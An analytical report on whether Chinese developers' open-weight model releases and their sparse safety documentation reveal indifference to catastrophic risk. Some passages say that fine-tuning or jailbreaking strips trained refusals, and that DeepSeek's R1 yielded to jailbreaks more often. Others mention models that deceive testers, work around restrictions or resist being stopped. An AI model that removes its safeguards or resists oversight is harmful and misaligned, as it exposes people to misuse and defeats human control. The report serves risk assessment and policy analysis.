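# What Chinese open-weight AI releases show about developers' attitudes to catastrophic risk

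## Open-weight models from China and the question about their developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Since early 2025, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and several other companies have released models that are months behind the world's most capable models, and they have usually published little about safety alongside them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models secret. Nobody can take back a published model, so the Chinese companies' practice is evidence about how seriously they take the possibility that AI could cause very large harm.

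### What a download gives away

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Their values are set by a long and expensive training process, and anyone who downloads them gets the result without paying for the training. Downloaders usually don't get the training data or the full code, so "open source", the term companies and newspapers prefer, overstates how open these models are. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) places models on a gradient from fully closed to freely downloadable and notes that few developers also share their data and training code.

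Most people use a hosted service rather than the weights themselves. They reach the model through the developer's website or programming interface (API), and it runs on the developer's machines. The developer can monitor requests, block some of them and change its filters quickly. It loses most of that control once outsiders run the model on their own hardware, as Inc. Russia explains in its account of the release policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026.

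Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harm. Filters around a hosted service stay on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but the new owner can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, and Özcan and colleagues say it takes minimal cost and effort. Users can also jailbreak a model by wording their requests to get around its refusals. People jailbreak hosted models too, but there the developer has a chance to notice and respond. Well-meaning users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training without noticing, and standard evaluations often miss the change. DeepSeek's own policy acknowledges the problem. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions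 for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), if the company may release a model's weights, it must test the model without the safeguards of its hosted service, because others could run it that way.

Publication is also irreversible. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can delete the model from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, but not the copies others have downloaded. Licence terms offer only weak protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

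Few people have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 in a heavily compressed form, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That makes running the model on a home computer nearly impossible. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a similar obstacle with the earlier Kimi K3. The suggested configuration for that model lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A lone amateur therefore has to use a smaller, weaker model, but a well-funded group can rent the hardware. Cloud companies can also run a downloaded model for their own customers. They can do this with DeepSeek's R1 without involving the developer, whereas Moonshot requires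 larger cloud companies to sign an agreement before they sell access to either of these Kimi models.

### Four kinds of catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large harm. Four kinds are at issue, and TechNode reports that DeepSeek's policy covers the same four.

- Cyberattacks: a model could find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, faster or on a larger scale than human attackers manage.
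- Chemical and biological weapons: a model could guide someone with ordinary training through steps towards a pathogen or a poison that they could not have worked out alone.
- Mass manipulation: a model could produce deceptive or persuasive material for millions of people at once, enough to distort an election or set off a panic.
- Loss of human control: a model that acts on its own could pursue ends that nobody gave it and resist attempts to stop it.

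Loss of control differs somewhat from the other catastrophic risks because it can happen without a malicious user. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes censorship, privacy and everyday errors. This distinction matters in China because the country's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on issues such as content control and user rights, so a company can screen carefully for forbidden political content and still be careless about the risk of its models helping someone create a pathogen.

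When Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, none of this had happened on a catastrophic scale through an open-weight model. They warned against taking comfort from that, since nobody was systematically tracking or testing for the point at which a release becomes dangerous.

### The developers

*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems by June 2026. The names that matter most here are these:

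- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model set off the largest one-day loss of market value that any company in US history had suffered, at the chipmaker Nvidia.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and publishes many of them, though it offers the larger Qwen 4 only through its API.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models.
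- Zhipu AI, which also goes by Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has worked on them with Tsinghua University.
- MiniMax makes the M series and launched its flagship M4 in December 2026.
- Tencent, the internet group behind WeChat, makes the Hy models.
- Xiaomi, best known for its phones, is a later arrival among the leading labs.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the contrast: it keeps its main models mostly closed, and its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, by the count of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

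Openness looks more like a decision these companies make model by model than a fixed principle. According to Stanford HAI, the search company Baidu pursued a closed strategy before it began releasing the weights of some flagship models. Alibaba moved in the opposite direction with Qwen 4.

### The releases

| Model | Developer | Date | Licence | Full weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | MIT | Yes |
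| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | Modified MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | MIT, DeepSeek's usual licence | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | Probably modified MIT, like K2 Thinking | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | MIT, DeepSeek's usual licence | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June 2026 | Probably unrestricted, like GLM-4.6 | Yes |
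| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Hosted 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | Moonshot's own | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | By September 2026 | Probably unrestricted, like GLM-4.6 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Hosted 23 October 2026; weights 4 November | Moonshot's own | Yes |

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a short, ordinary software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the product, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Moonshot has been adding conditions. For K2 Thinking, it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* noted. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes a further condition for K3. A business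 that sells access to language models and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports much the same terms for the newer model. These conditions protect Moonshot's income and name but do nothing to stop a user who wants help with a weapon.

For each of the latest Kimi models, Moonshot opened its hosted service first and published the weights 11 or 12 days later, having announced the date in advance. "Full weights" means the weights of the finished model, and Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity data.

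### How far behind the frontier

How much a release could matter depends partly on how good the model is, which is usually measured in months behind the frontier. The Substack writer scaling01 distinguishes two such gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was where the laggard is now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

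Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has the most thorough series. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In data through December 2025, every frontier model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, roughly seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April. The uncertainty around each score spans several points, so the gap for any single model is a rough estimate.

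A second, smaller estimate from Epoch AI is often confused with the first. In May 2026, Epoch put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That comparison sorts models by openness rather than nationality, and it covers a few months rather than three years. Later evidence looks less favorable to the Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models on a broad set of benchmarks, scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. The firm had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat, so the gap has probably widened, but by less than it appears.

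The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to explain the size of the gap, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes its estimate. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, reduces the lag by about six and a half months. The remaining lag of about six and a half months is close to the one Epoch observes. The match gives the estimate some support, but it could be partly luck, and the distillation figure rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months to the American lead, because Epoch dates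 models by public release and American companies often hold their best ones back for months.

Other estimates fall on either side. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model eight months older, while DeepSeek claimed rough parity with much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months between open and closed models, based on the length of task that a model can complete. A Chinese lag of roughly six or seven months behind the United States seems the fairest estimate for late 2026.

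Even a fair average can hide large differences between fields. In Moonshot's published scores for K3.1 Pro, reprinted by ITHome, the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by more than seven. On a scientific test with a similar name, it scored 38.1 to Astra's 68.1. A model that is six months behind in general may be level with the frontier in one dangerous field and a year behind in another, and none of these indexes was designed to identify those fields. DeepSeek's policy sensibly classifies its models separately in each risk area for this reason.

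A lag of half a year doesn't leave much time, either. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese equivalent within months. If the Chinese developer follows the practice in the table, anyone will be able to copy that model's weights.

The table lists nine releases in under two years, all of which can be downloaded and none of which can be recalled. Sceptics expected Chinese developers to disregard catastrophic risk, and these releases appear to support them. But a company might publish a model because it hasn't considered catastrophic risk, or because it has and judged that particular model harmless, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two. Does the release record, read alongside what these developers documented, tested, promised and eventually held back, support the sceptics?

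## Rival explanations and what each predicts

Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models and publish little about safety alongside them. There are at least five possible explanations, and some account for only one of these two facts.

The indifference explanation is that developers publish weights because they don't believe in catastrophic risk or don't care about it. It accounts for both facts and underlies the sceptical prediction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode from summer 2026 that tries to rebut this view, says that about half of American arguments over AI policy end when someone proposes a safety duty and someone else replies that China doesn't care about AI safety. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference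 in Shanghai in July. Graylin found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and give very little priority to loss of control. These are one visitor's impressions, but they fit a mild version of indifference, in which companies don't think about catastrophic risk until a regulator asks.

According to the below-threshold explanation, developers accept the risk in principle but judged their models too weak to pose it. This also explains both facts, since a harmless model needs neither secrecy nor a long safety report. But it becomes less plausible as models improve. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old. Zhipu had reported no cyber results. It might reasonably have thought a model of that strength was safe to publish,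 but it would have had to test the model to know how strong it was.

The commercial explanation is that developers publish weights to win users, talent, reputation and cloud customers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes one commercial benefit: cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robotics, and that use helps developers improve the next model. Commercial motives can also lead developers to keep weights closed. Lab leaders told Graylin that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons.

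The state-policy explanation is that developers publish or withhold weights because government policy favours it. Xi Jinping praised open source at the Shanghai conference, and the lab leaders there said that no official had pressed them to close their models. In the same month, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Because this explanation covers both publishing and withholding, it can fit any decision after the fact, so it has to be tested by timing. It predicts that companies will change course soon after the policy does, and that several will do so together.

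Finally, the capacity explanation is that developers test and document little because they lack staff, computing power or expertise. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests, although people who want more chips have an incentive to say this. Lack of capacity could explain why developers document little, but not why they publish weights.

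*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who has also written a paper on Chinese AI regulation with James Zhang and others, raises a good objection to this explanation. Chinese rules already require companies to filter their training data and to test their models extensively against a list of 31 censorship risks. The companies manage this, so they evidently have some capacity for testing, and they use it for what the state requires.

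### Which explanations leave room for sincerity

Of these explanations, only indifference rules out a sincere commitment to safety. The below-threshold explanation requires some sincerity, because a company has to accept that a risk is real before it can judge that a model is too weak to pose it. A company short of staff can sincerely make a promise it can't yet keep. This excuse weakens as the company gets richer, and a company that can't test a model can still delay publishing it. The commercial and state-policy explanations don't settle whether a company is sincere. An executive can want customers and also fear engineered pathogens, and outsiders learn which matters more to the executive only when the two conflict.

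Several of the five explanations can be true at once. DeepSeek in 2025 might have been a small company that judged its model harmless and published it to become famous, with Beijing's approval. That account combines four of the five. The other three parts would still hold if DeepSeek had instead been uninterested in whether the model was harmful. Showing that a company had strong commercial reasons to publish therefore doesn't rule out indifference, since an indifferent company would have the same reasons.

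### Where the predictions differ

For each explanation, the table lists what one would expect to see if it alone were true. The entries are inferences from the explanations, not findings about any company.

| Explanation | Documentation at launch | Private testing | As capability rises | When the firm takes the lead | Response to new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Little, however strong the model | None for catastrophic risk | Same release habits | Publishes its best weights if that suits it | Does the legal minimum |
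| Below-threshold | Little for weak models, more for strong ones | Enough to support the judgement | More testing, more caution | Withholds or weakens a model that it can't show to be safe | Accepts duties tied to capability, may anticipate them |
| Commercial | Whatever customers want to see | Where a failure would cost sales | Closes models that it can charge for | Sells access and keeps the weights | Complies where its markets depend on it |
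| State-policy | Whatever officials require | What officials ask for, perhaps reported only to them | Follows changes in policy | Waits for a signal from Beijing | Complies quickly, along with its rivals |
| Capacity | Thin, improving with staff and money | Patchy, or left to outside institutes | Testing lags behind the models | Little change unless resources grow | Willing but late |

People argue most about the documentation developers publish at launch, but this evidence does little to distinguish between the five explanations, because they all predict little documentation for a middling model.

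Obedience to binding rules is also weak evidence of developers' attitudes, because nearly any Chinese company will obey them. Graylin reports that developers follow the existing rules even though they find them burdensome. Voluntary behaviour is better evidence, and developers have so far had plenty of discretion. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, noted in July that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release. But developers talk to regulators regularly, so a step that looks voluntary may be a response to informal pressure.

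A company that trails can argue that its release adds little danger, because anyone who wants a stronger open model can already download one. The leading company can't argue this, so taking the lead is a harder test of its attitude to risk. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy builds this distinction into three levels. A model at the lowest level trails the best open models in a given risk area. A model at the middle level has matched or passed them but still trails the leading closed systems, and one at the top level has matched or passed those too. DeepSeek will therefore face its own strictest conditions only if it matches or passes the leading closed systems in at least one risk area.

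If a leading company does withhold its weights, it might be worried about misuse, it might want to charge for access, or officials might have told it to. Looking at its hosted service can only partly distinguish these explanations. DeepSeek's policy treats hosted access and downloads separately, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out, so approval for the website or API doesn't amount to approval for download. That makes sense as a safety measure, but it would also suit a company that wanted to sell its best model.

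In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), writers gave odds on what would happen to the first Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos. Three of them put the chance of an ordinary release with minimal government intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%. A fourth thought it most likely that the state would keep the model for itself. They reasoned mostly about officials and money, and said little about what developers believe about catastrophic risk. If they are right about what drives these decisions, even withholding a model might reveal little about its developer's attitude to that risk.

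### The argument from silence

In December 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released V3.2, Shakeel Hashim put the sceptics' case well in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. He observed that there was no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation. He conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private, and that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous.

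The argument holds despite those concessions, because it concerns how DeepSeek decides what to release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their own models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. Those companies had some control over misuse because they hosted their models. DeepSeek would give up that control by publishing its weights, so it had more reason than they did to test beforehand. At some point an open model will cross a dangerous threshold, and a developer that doesn't test won't know when. Hashim cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a precedent. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the original has been taken down.

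Later evidence extends the argument beyond one model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31 of them, and the result was available by launch for just nine, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The LessWrong post goes further than Hashim by estimating the quality of DeepSeek's private testing. Its author had heard of an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations without publishing them, and gave less than a one in five chance that the company's internal tests were state of the art.

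Developers may test models without publishing the results, as SemiAnalysis points out about its own count. Its method was also strict. According to Arab48's Arabic account of the study (2026), it didn't count general statements that a company tests its models, or apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. DeepSeek has made such a statement, saying that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. Outside bodies also assess models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, carried out safety assessments in 2025 and has invited companies to register for its first batch of 2026. These assessments don't show what developers test themselves.

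A company might run a reassuring test and not publish it simply because nobody requires it to. American companies are under more pressure to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that several of them published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so their openness is partly a response to law. This makes the lack of published tests from Chinese companies weaker evidence that they are indifferent to the risk. It hardly excuses them, though, because outsiders can't check unpublished tests, and anyone who downloads the weights has to trust that the developer was careful.

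About ten months before Hashim wrote, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the situation quite differently in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He noted that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The wording closely resembled the commitments that leading Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments at the time, but Singer didn't take the others' absence as proof of indifference. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic version in its own political language.

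Singer and Hashim can both be right. Singer's title refers to promises, and companies can converge on promises while their practices stay far apart. Neither author had seen a test take place or a company decide to skip one. Singer relied on a document that companies had signed, and Hashim relied on the absence of a section from another document.

### How much silence can prove

Evidence separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

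likelihood ratio = P(evidence | indifference) ÷ P(evidence | below-threshold)

Updating a belief means multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence may look.

Suppose, for illustration, there is a 0.95 probability that an indifferent developer would publish no safety tests with a release, and a 0.80 probability that a developer that judged its model too weak to be dangerous would publish none, because it would see little to report. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A release without published tests should therefore move someone who began with even odds between the two explanations to about 54% for indifference, and someone who began at 20% to about 23%.

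Published tests would be much stronger evidence than silence. On the same numbers, an indifferent developer publishes tests with probability 0.05, while a below-threshold developer, which takes the risk seriously, publishes them with probability 0.20. Publication is therefore four times as likely from the below-threshold developer, and seeing it would lower the probability of indifference from 50% to 20%. Silence barely changes the estimate because both kinds of developer usually publish nothing.

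A developer's silence is stronger evidence of indifference when its model is more capable. If independent tests showed that a model was near the frontier in cyberattacks, a developer that accepted that the risk was real would have a lot to explain, and its probability of staying silent might fall to 0.30. The ratio would then rise to about 3.2, turning even odds into a 76% probability of indifference. This is why Zhipu's silence about GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities is more troubling than DeepSeek's silence about V3.2, if Hashim was right that V3.2 was too weak to be dangerous. However, the calculation includes only two explanations, and a company that lacked the staff to run cyber tests would have been just as silent.

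A company's repeated silences are not independent evidence of its attitude. The same few people probably prepare each release from the same template, and if they left out safety tests last time, they will probably leave them out again, whatever their original reasons. Multiplying the weak ratio of 1.19 by itself for twenty silent releases gives odds of about 31 to 1, or 97%, for indifference, but this assumes that the company decided from scratch each time.

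How much the second release's silence counts as evidence depends on how probable it is under each explanation, *given the first silence*. Suppose that probability is 0.99 under indifference and 0.98 under the below-threshold explanation. Each further silent release then multiplies the odds of indifference by only about 1.01. After twenty releases the estimate is about 59%, far below 97%. If a single company-wide decision settled the matter for good, the other nineteen releases add no evidence and the estimate stays at 54%.

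The same caution applies to SemiAnalysis's 857 releases, which come from nine companies. The companies also name and count versions and sizes differently, so what one firm treats as a single model may be counted as ten releases at another. The nine firms aren't independent either, since they face the same regulators. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* also reports that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example for their turn to open models. If the other firms copied DeepSeek's decision to publish weights, they may well have copied its thin documentation too.

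Repeated silence is informative when something important has changed in between. The below-threshold explanation predicts that a company that said nothing about a weak model would speak about one that can break into computer networks. If the company releases such a model two years later and still says nothing, its silence is evidence against that explanation.

### Costly signals

If silence is weak evidence, what would be strong evidence of a developer's attitude? Diplomats have a similar problem when they try to judge another country's intentions, and the literature on international relations has an answer in costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It describes four kinds:

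- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and would lose face by breaking it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays from the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: the sender takes on payments that fall due later, for example by accepting continuing verification.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can recover the money over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

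The commitments that the companies signed in December 2024 constrained them only weakly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rival states, explains that a promise is credible only if even an aggressive actor would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, an aggressive actor can make the same promise, wait until it is powerful and then break it.

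They add two problems that also apply to companies. A party that makes a promise while weak may break it once strong, because it then has more to gain from doing so. DeepSeek signed its commitments when it had no world-leading model to hold back. Intentions can also change, since different people may be in charge when the promise has to be kept. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned by July 2026, so the people who influence its releases may no longer be the ones who signed.

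The same problem exists outside China. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct, and it concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice. This reason for discounting a Chinese developer's signed commitments also applies to those of American developers.

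Giving up revenue for safety is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing voluntary commitments, because an indifferent company has hardly any reason to do it. Suppose a sincere company would sign a set of commitments with probability 0.95 and an indifferent one with probability 0.80, since signing is nearly free and pleases the government. Starting from even odds, signing raises the probability that a company is sincere to about 54%, a shift as small as the one silence produced in the other direction. Now suppose a sincere company would give up revenue for safety with probability 0.40 and an indifferent one with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the sacrifice raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 80%. Its absence proves little, because most sincere companies in this example never make it.

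The company has to bear a real cost because of the risk. Withholding weights doesn't necessarily qualify, since a company that charges for access may earn more by keeping them private. Moonshot's decision to train K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity data is a better candidate, because it could make the model less useful to paying customers of the hosted service as well as to people who download it. Delaying the hosted service would cost even more, because customers could go to a rival in the meantime.

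## Reading what developers published about safety

Published safety tests are better evidence of a developer's attitude than the absence of tests, but "safety test" can mean a count of rude answers or a trial of whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon. To judge a Chinese release, a reader needs to know what thorough documentation looks like and where a developer might have put it.

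### What a full system card contains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most detailed system cards, and Anthropic's often run to more than a hundred pages. Formats differ, but a full card covers roughly these subjects:

- The model: the exact version tested, how the developer trained it, and how people will get access to it.
- Everyday behaviour: how often the model helps with harmful requests, refuses harmless ones, gives in to jailbreaks or reveals personal data.
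- Dangerous capabilities: how much the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, measured when it isn't refusing.
- Loss of control: whether the model deceives its testers, hides abilities or works around restrictions, and how well it can act on its own.
- The decision: the level of risk at which the developer would hold a model back or add safeguards, where this model falls, and which outsiders checked the results.

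For an open-weight model, the results of dangerous-capability tests matter more than refusal rates. A refusal rate measures how often the model declines harmful requests, which fine-tuning can change without removing what the model knows about pathogens or software flaws. A developer could publish a perfect refusal score for a model that becomes dangerous a week later, after someone else fine-tunes it. A score measured with a hosted service's filters on is no better a guide, because the downloaded model runs without those filters.

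A full system card is a reasonable standard for disclosure, but even the best cards have gaps, and publishing one doesn't prove that a developer manages its risks well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that companies across the industry still failed to meet basic requirements, such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for adding safeguards. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute praised OpenAI for strong external testing but asked it to make its thresholds measurable and to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

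### Where to look

The first place to look is the model card, the page on Hugging Face that accompanies the weights. For most Chinese models it consists of benchmark scores, instructions for running the model and the licence. It usually links to a technical report on how the developer built and trained the model. Any safety section is most likely to be in that report. Some results come out later, in a revised report or a journal article. Companies may also have transparency pages that describe their general practice.

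When one of these documents mentions safety, the reader still has to check that it reports a finding rather than a promise, that the finding applies to this version of the model, and that the developer published it before the weights. The vocabulary can also be misleading. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, has a group of "alignment" benchmarks that measure how well the model follows instructions, writes, and pleases human judges. Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese document about *anquan* may be about leaked data.

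DeepSeek's transparency page, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, mentions safety but doesn't settle how the company views catastrophic risk. The safety measures it lists include model assessments, an internal risk management system and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. It gives no results and doesn't tie these measures to a particular model. The misuse risks it names are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

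The page is vague on other subjects too. According to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether it collected all the training data for its V3 model itself or took some from existing public datasets. So the vagueness about safety may partly reflect how DeepSeek writes such pages rather than its views on catastrophic risk.

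### SemiAnalysis's count

SemiAnalysis did this kind of search on a large scale for *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, published in October 2026. It reviewed 857 releases from nine companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, a smaller startup.

According to Arab48, the researchers collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. They recorded each model's release date, licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a release only if they found a figure or substantive conclusion, specific to that model, about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

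| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| A claim of testing without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

According to SecurityLab's Russian account of the study (2026), developers published 16 of the 22 later results after the release, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. The timing of the other six remains unexplained. A developer can still tighten a hosted model's filters in response to a late result, but by then people have already made their own copies of an open-weight model.

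The results available by launch had little to do with catastrophic risk. SecurityLab reports that only four of those nine documents covered the model's behaviour and three covered cyber or biological capabilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper dangerous-capability evaluation. According to The Indian Express, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

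Developers published results slightly more often for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, than for releases overall. Published results are missing for 93% of reasoning models, compared with more than 96% of all releases. One would hope for this difference, since reasoning models include many of the most capable systems. SecurityLab nevertheless presents them as the most noticeable gap, based on the 93% figure.

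The headline figure of 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis counted every size and dated version separately. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, it gets credit for one release in eight. A rival that publishes a single model with the same results gets a perfect score. This rule makes sense for refusals, because a small model may behave quite differently from a large one. It makes less sense for dangerous capabilities, because if the largest model can't help someone make a pathogen, the smaller versions almost certainly can't either. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

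The period is also a problem because it begins in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere tested language models for catastrophic risk and few models were strong enough to need testing. Leaving out the early years would probably raise the percentage, though SemiAnalysis's totals don't show by how much.

In another respect, the count is generous, because a release counts even if its only result is a privacy or toxicity score, which doesn't measure whether a model can break into a power company. For catastrophic risk, the three launch documents with cyber or biological tests are a better guide than the 31 releases with any result.

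This method also misses some tests. CAICT, the government think tank, tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in 2025 but didn't name the models in most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI. Readers can't match those results to a release, so the results can't count as disclosures under SemiAnalysis's rules.

### Four DeepSeek releases

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with a detailed technical report on the model's design, training and benchmark scores. The report contained no safety results, although the company evidently had the time and skill to write a long technical document.

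R1 followed on 20 January 2025, with a paper that mentioned safety training mostly in passing. The team reported that training R1 to avoid harmful answers made it refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, so it scored lower than V3. Without that training, the team wrote, R1 could have scored above 70%. Since these were factual questions in Chinese, R1 may well have been avoiding political topics rather than dangerous ones. The paper did not report how often R1 helped with harmful requests.

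On 17 September 2025, 240 days after DeepSeek released R1's weights, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement includes a safety evaluation. The team ran R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own, tested it in 50 languages, and tried to jailbreak it. They judged the model itself moderately safe, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with their "risk control system", a filter around the hosted service.

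The jailbreak results were worse. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, notes that DeepSeek's own figures showed a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek again pointed to its risk control system, which doesn't come with the weights. The team advised developers who build services on open models to add a similar system, but someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to do so.

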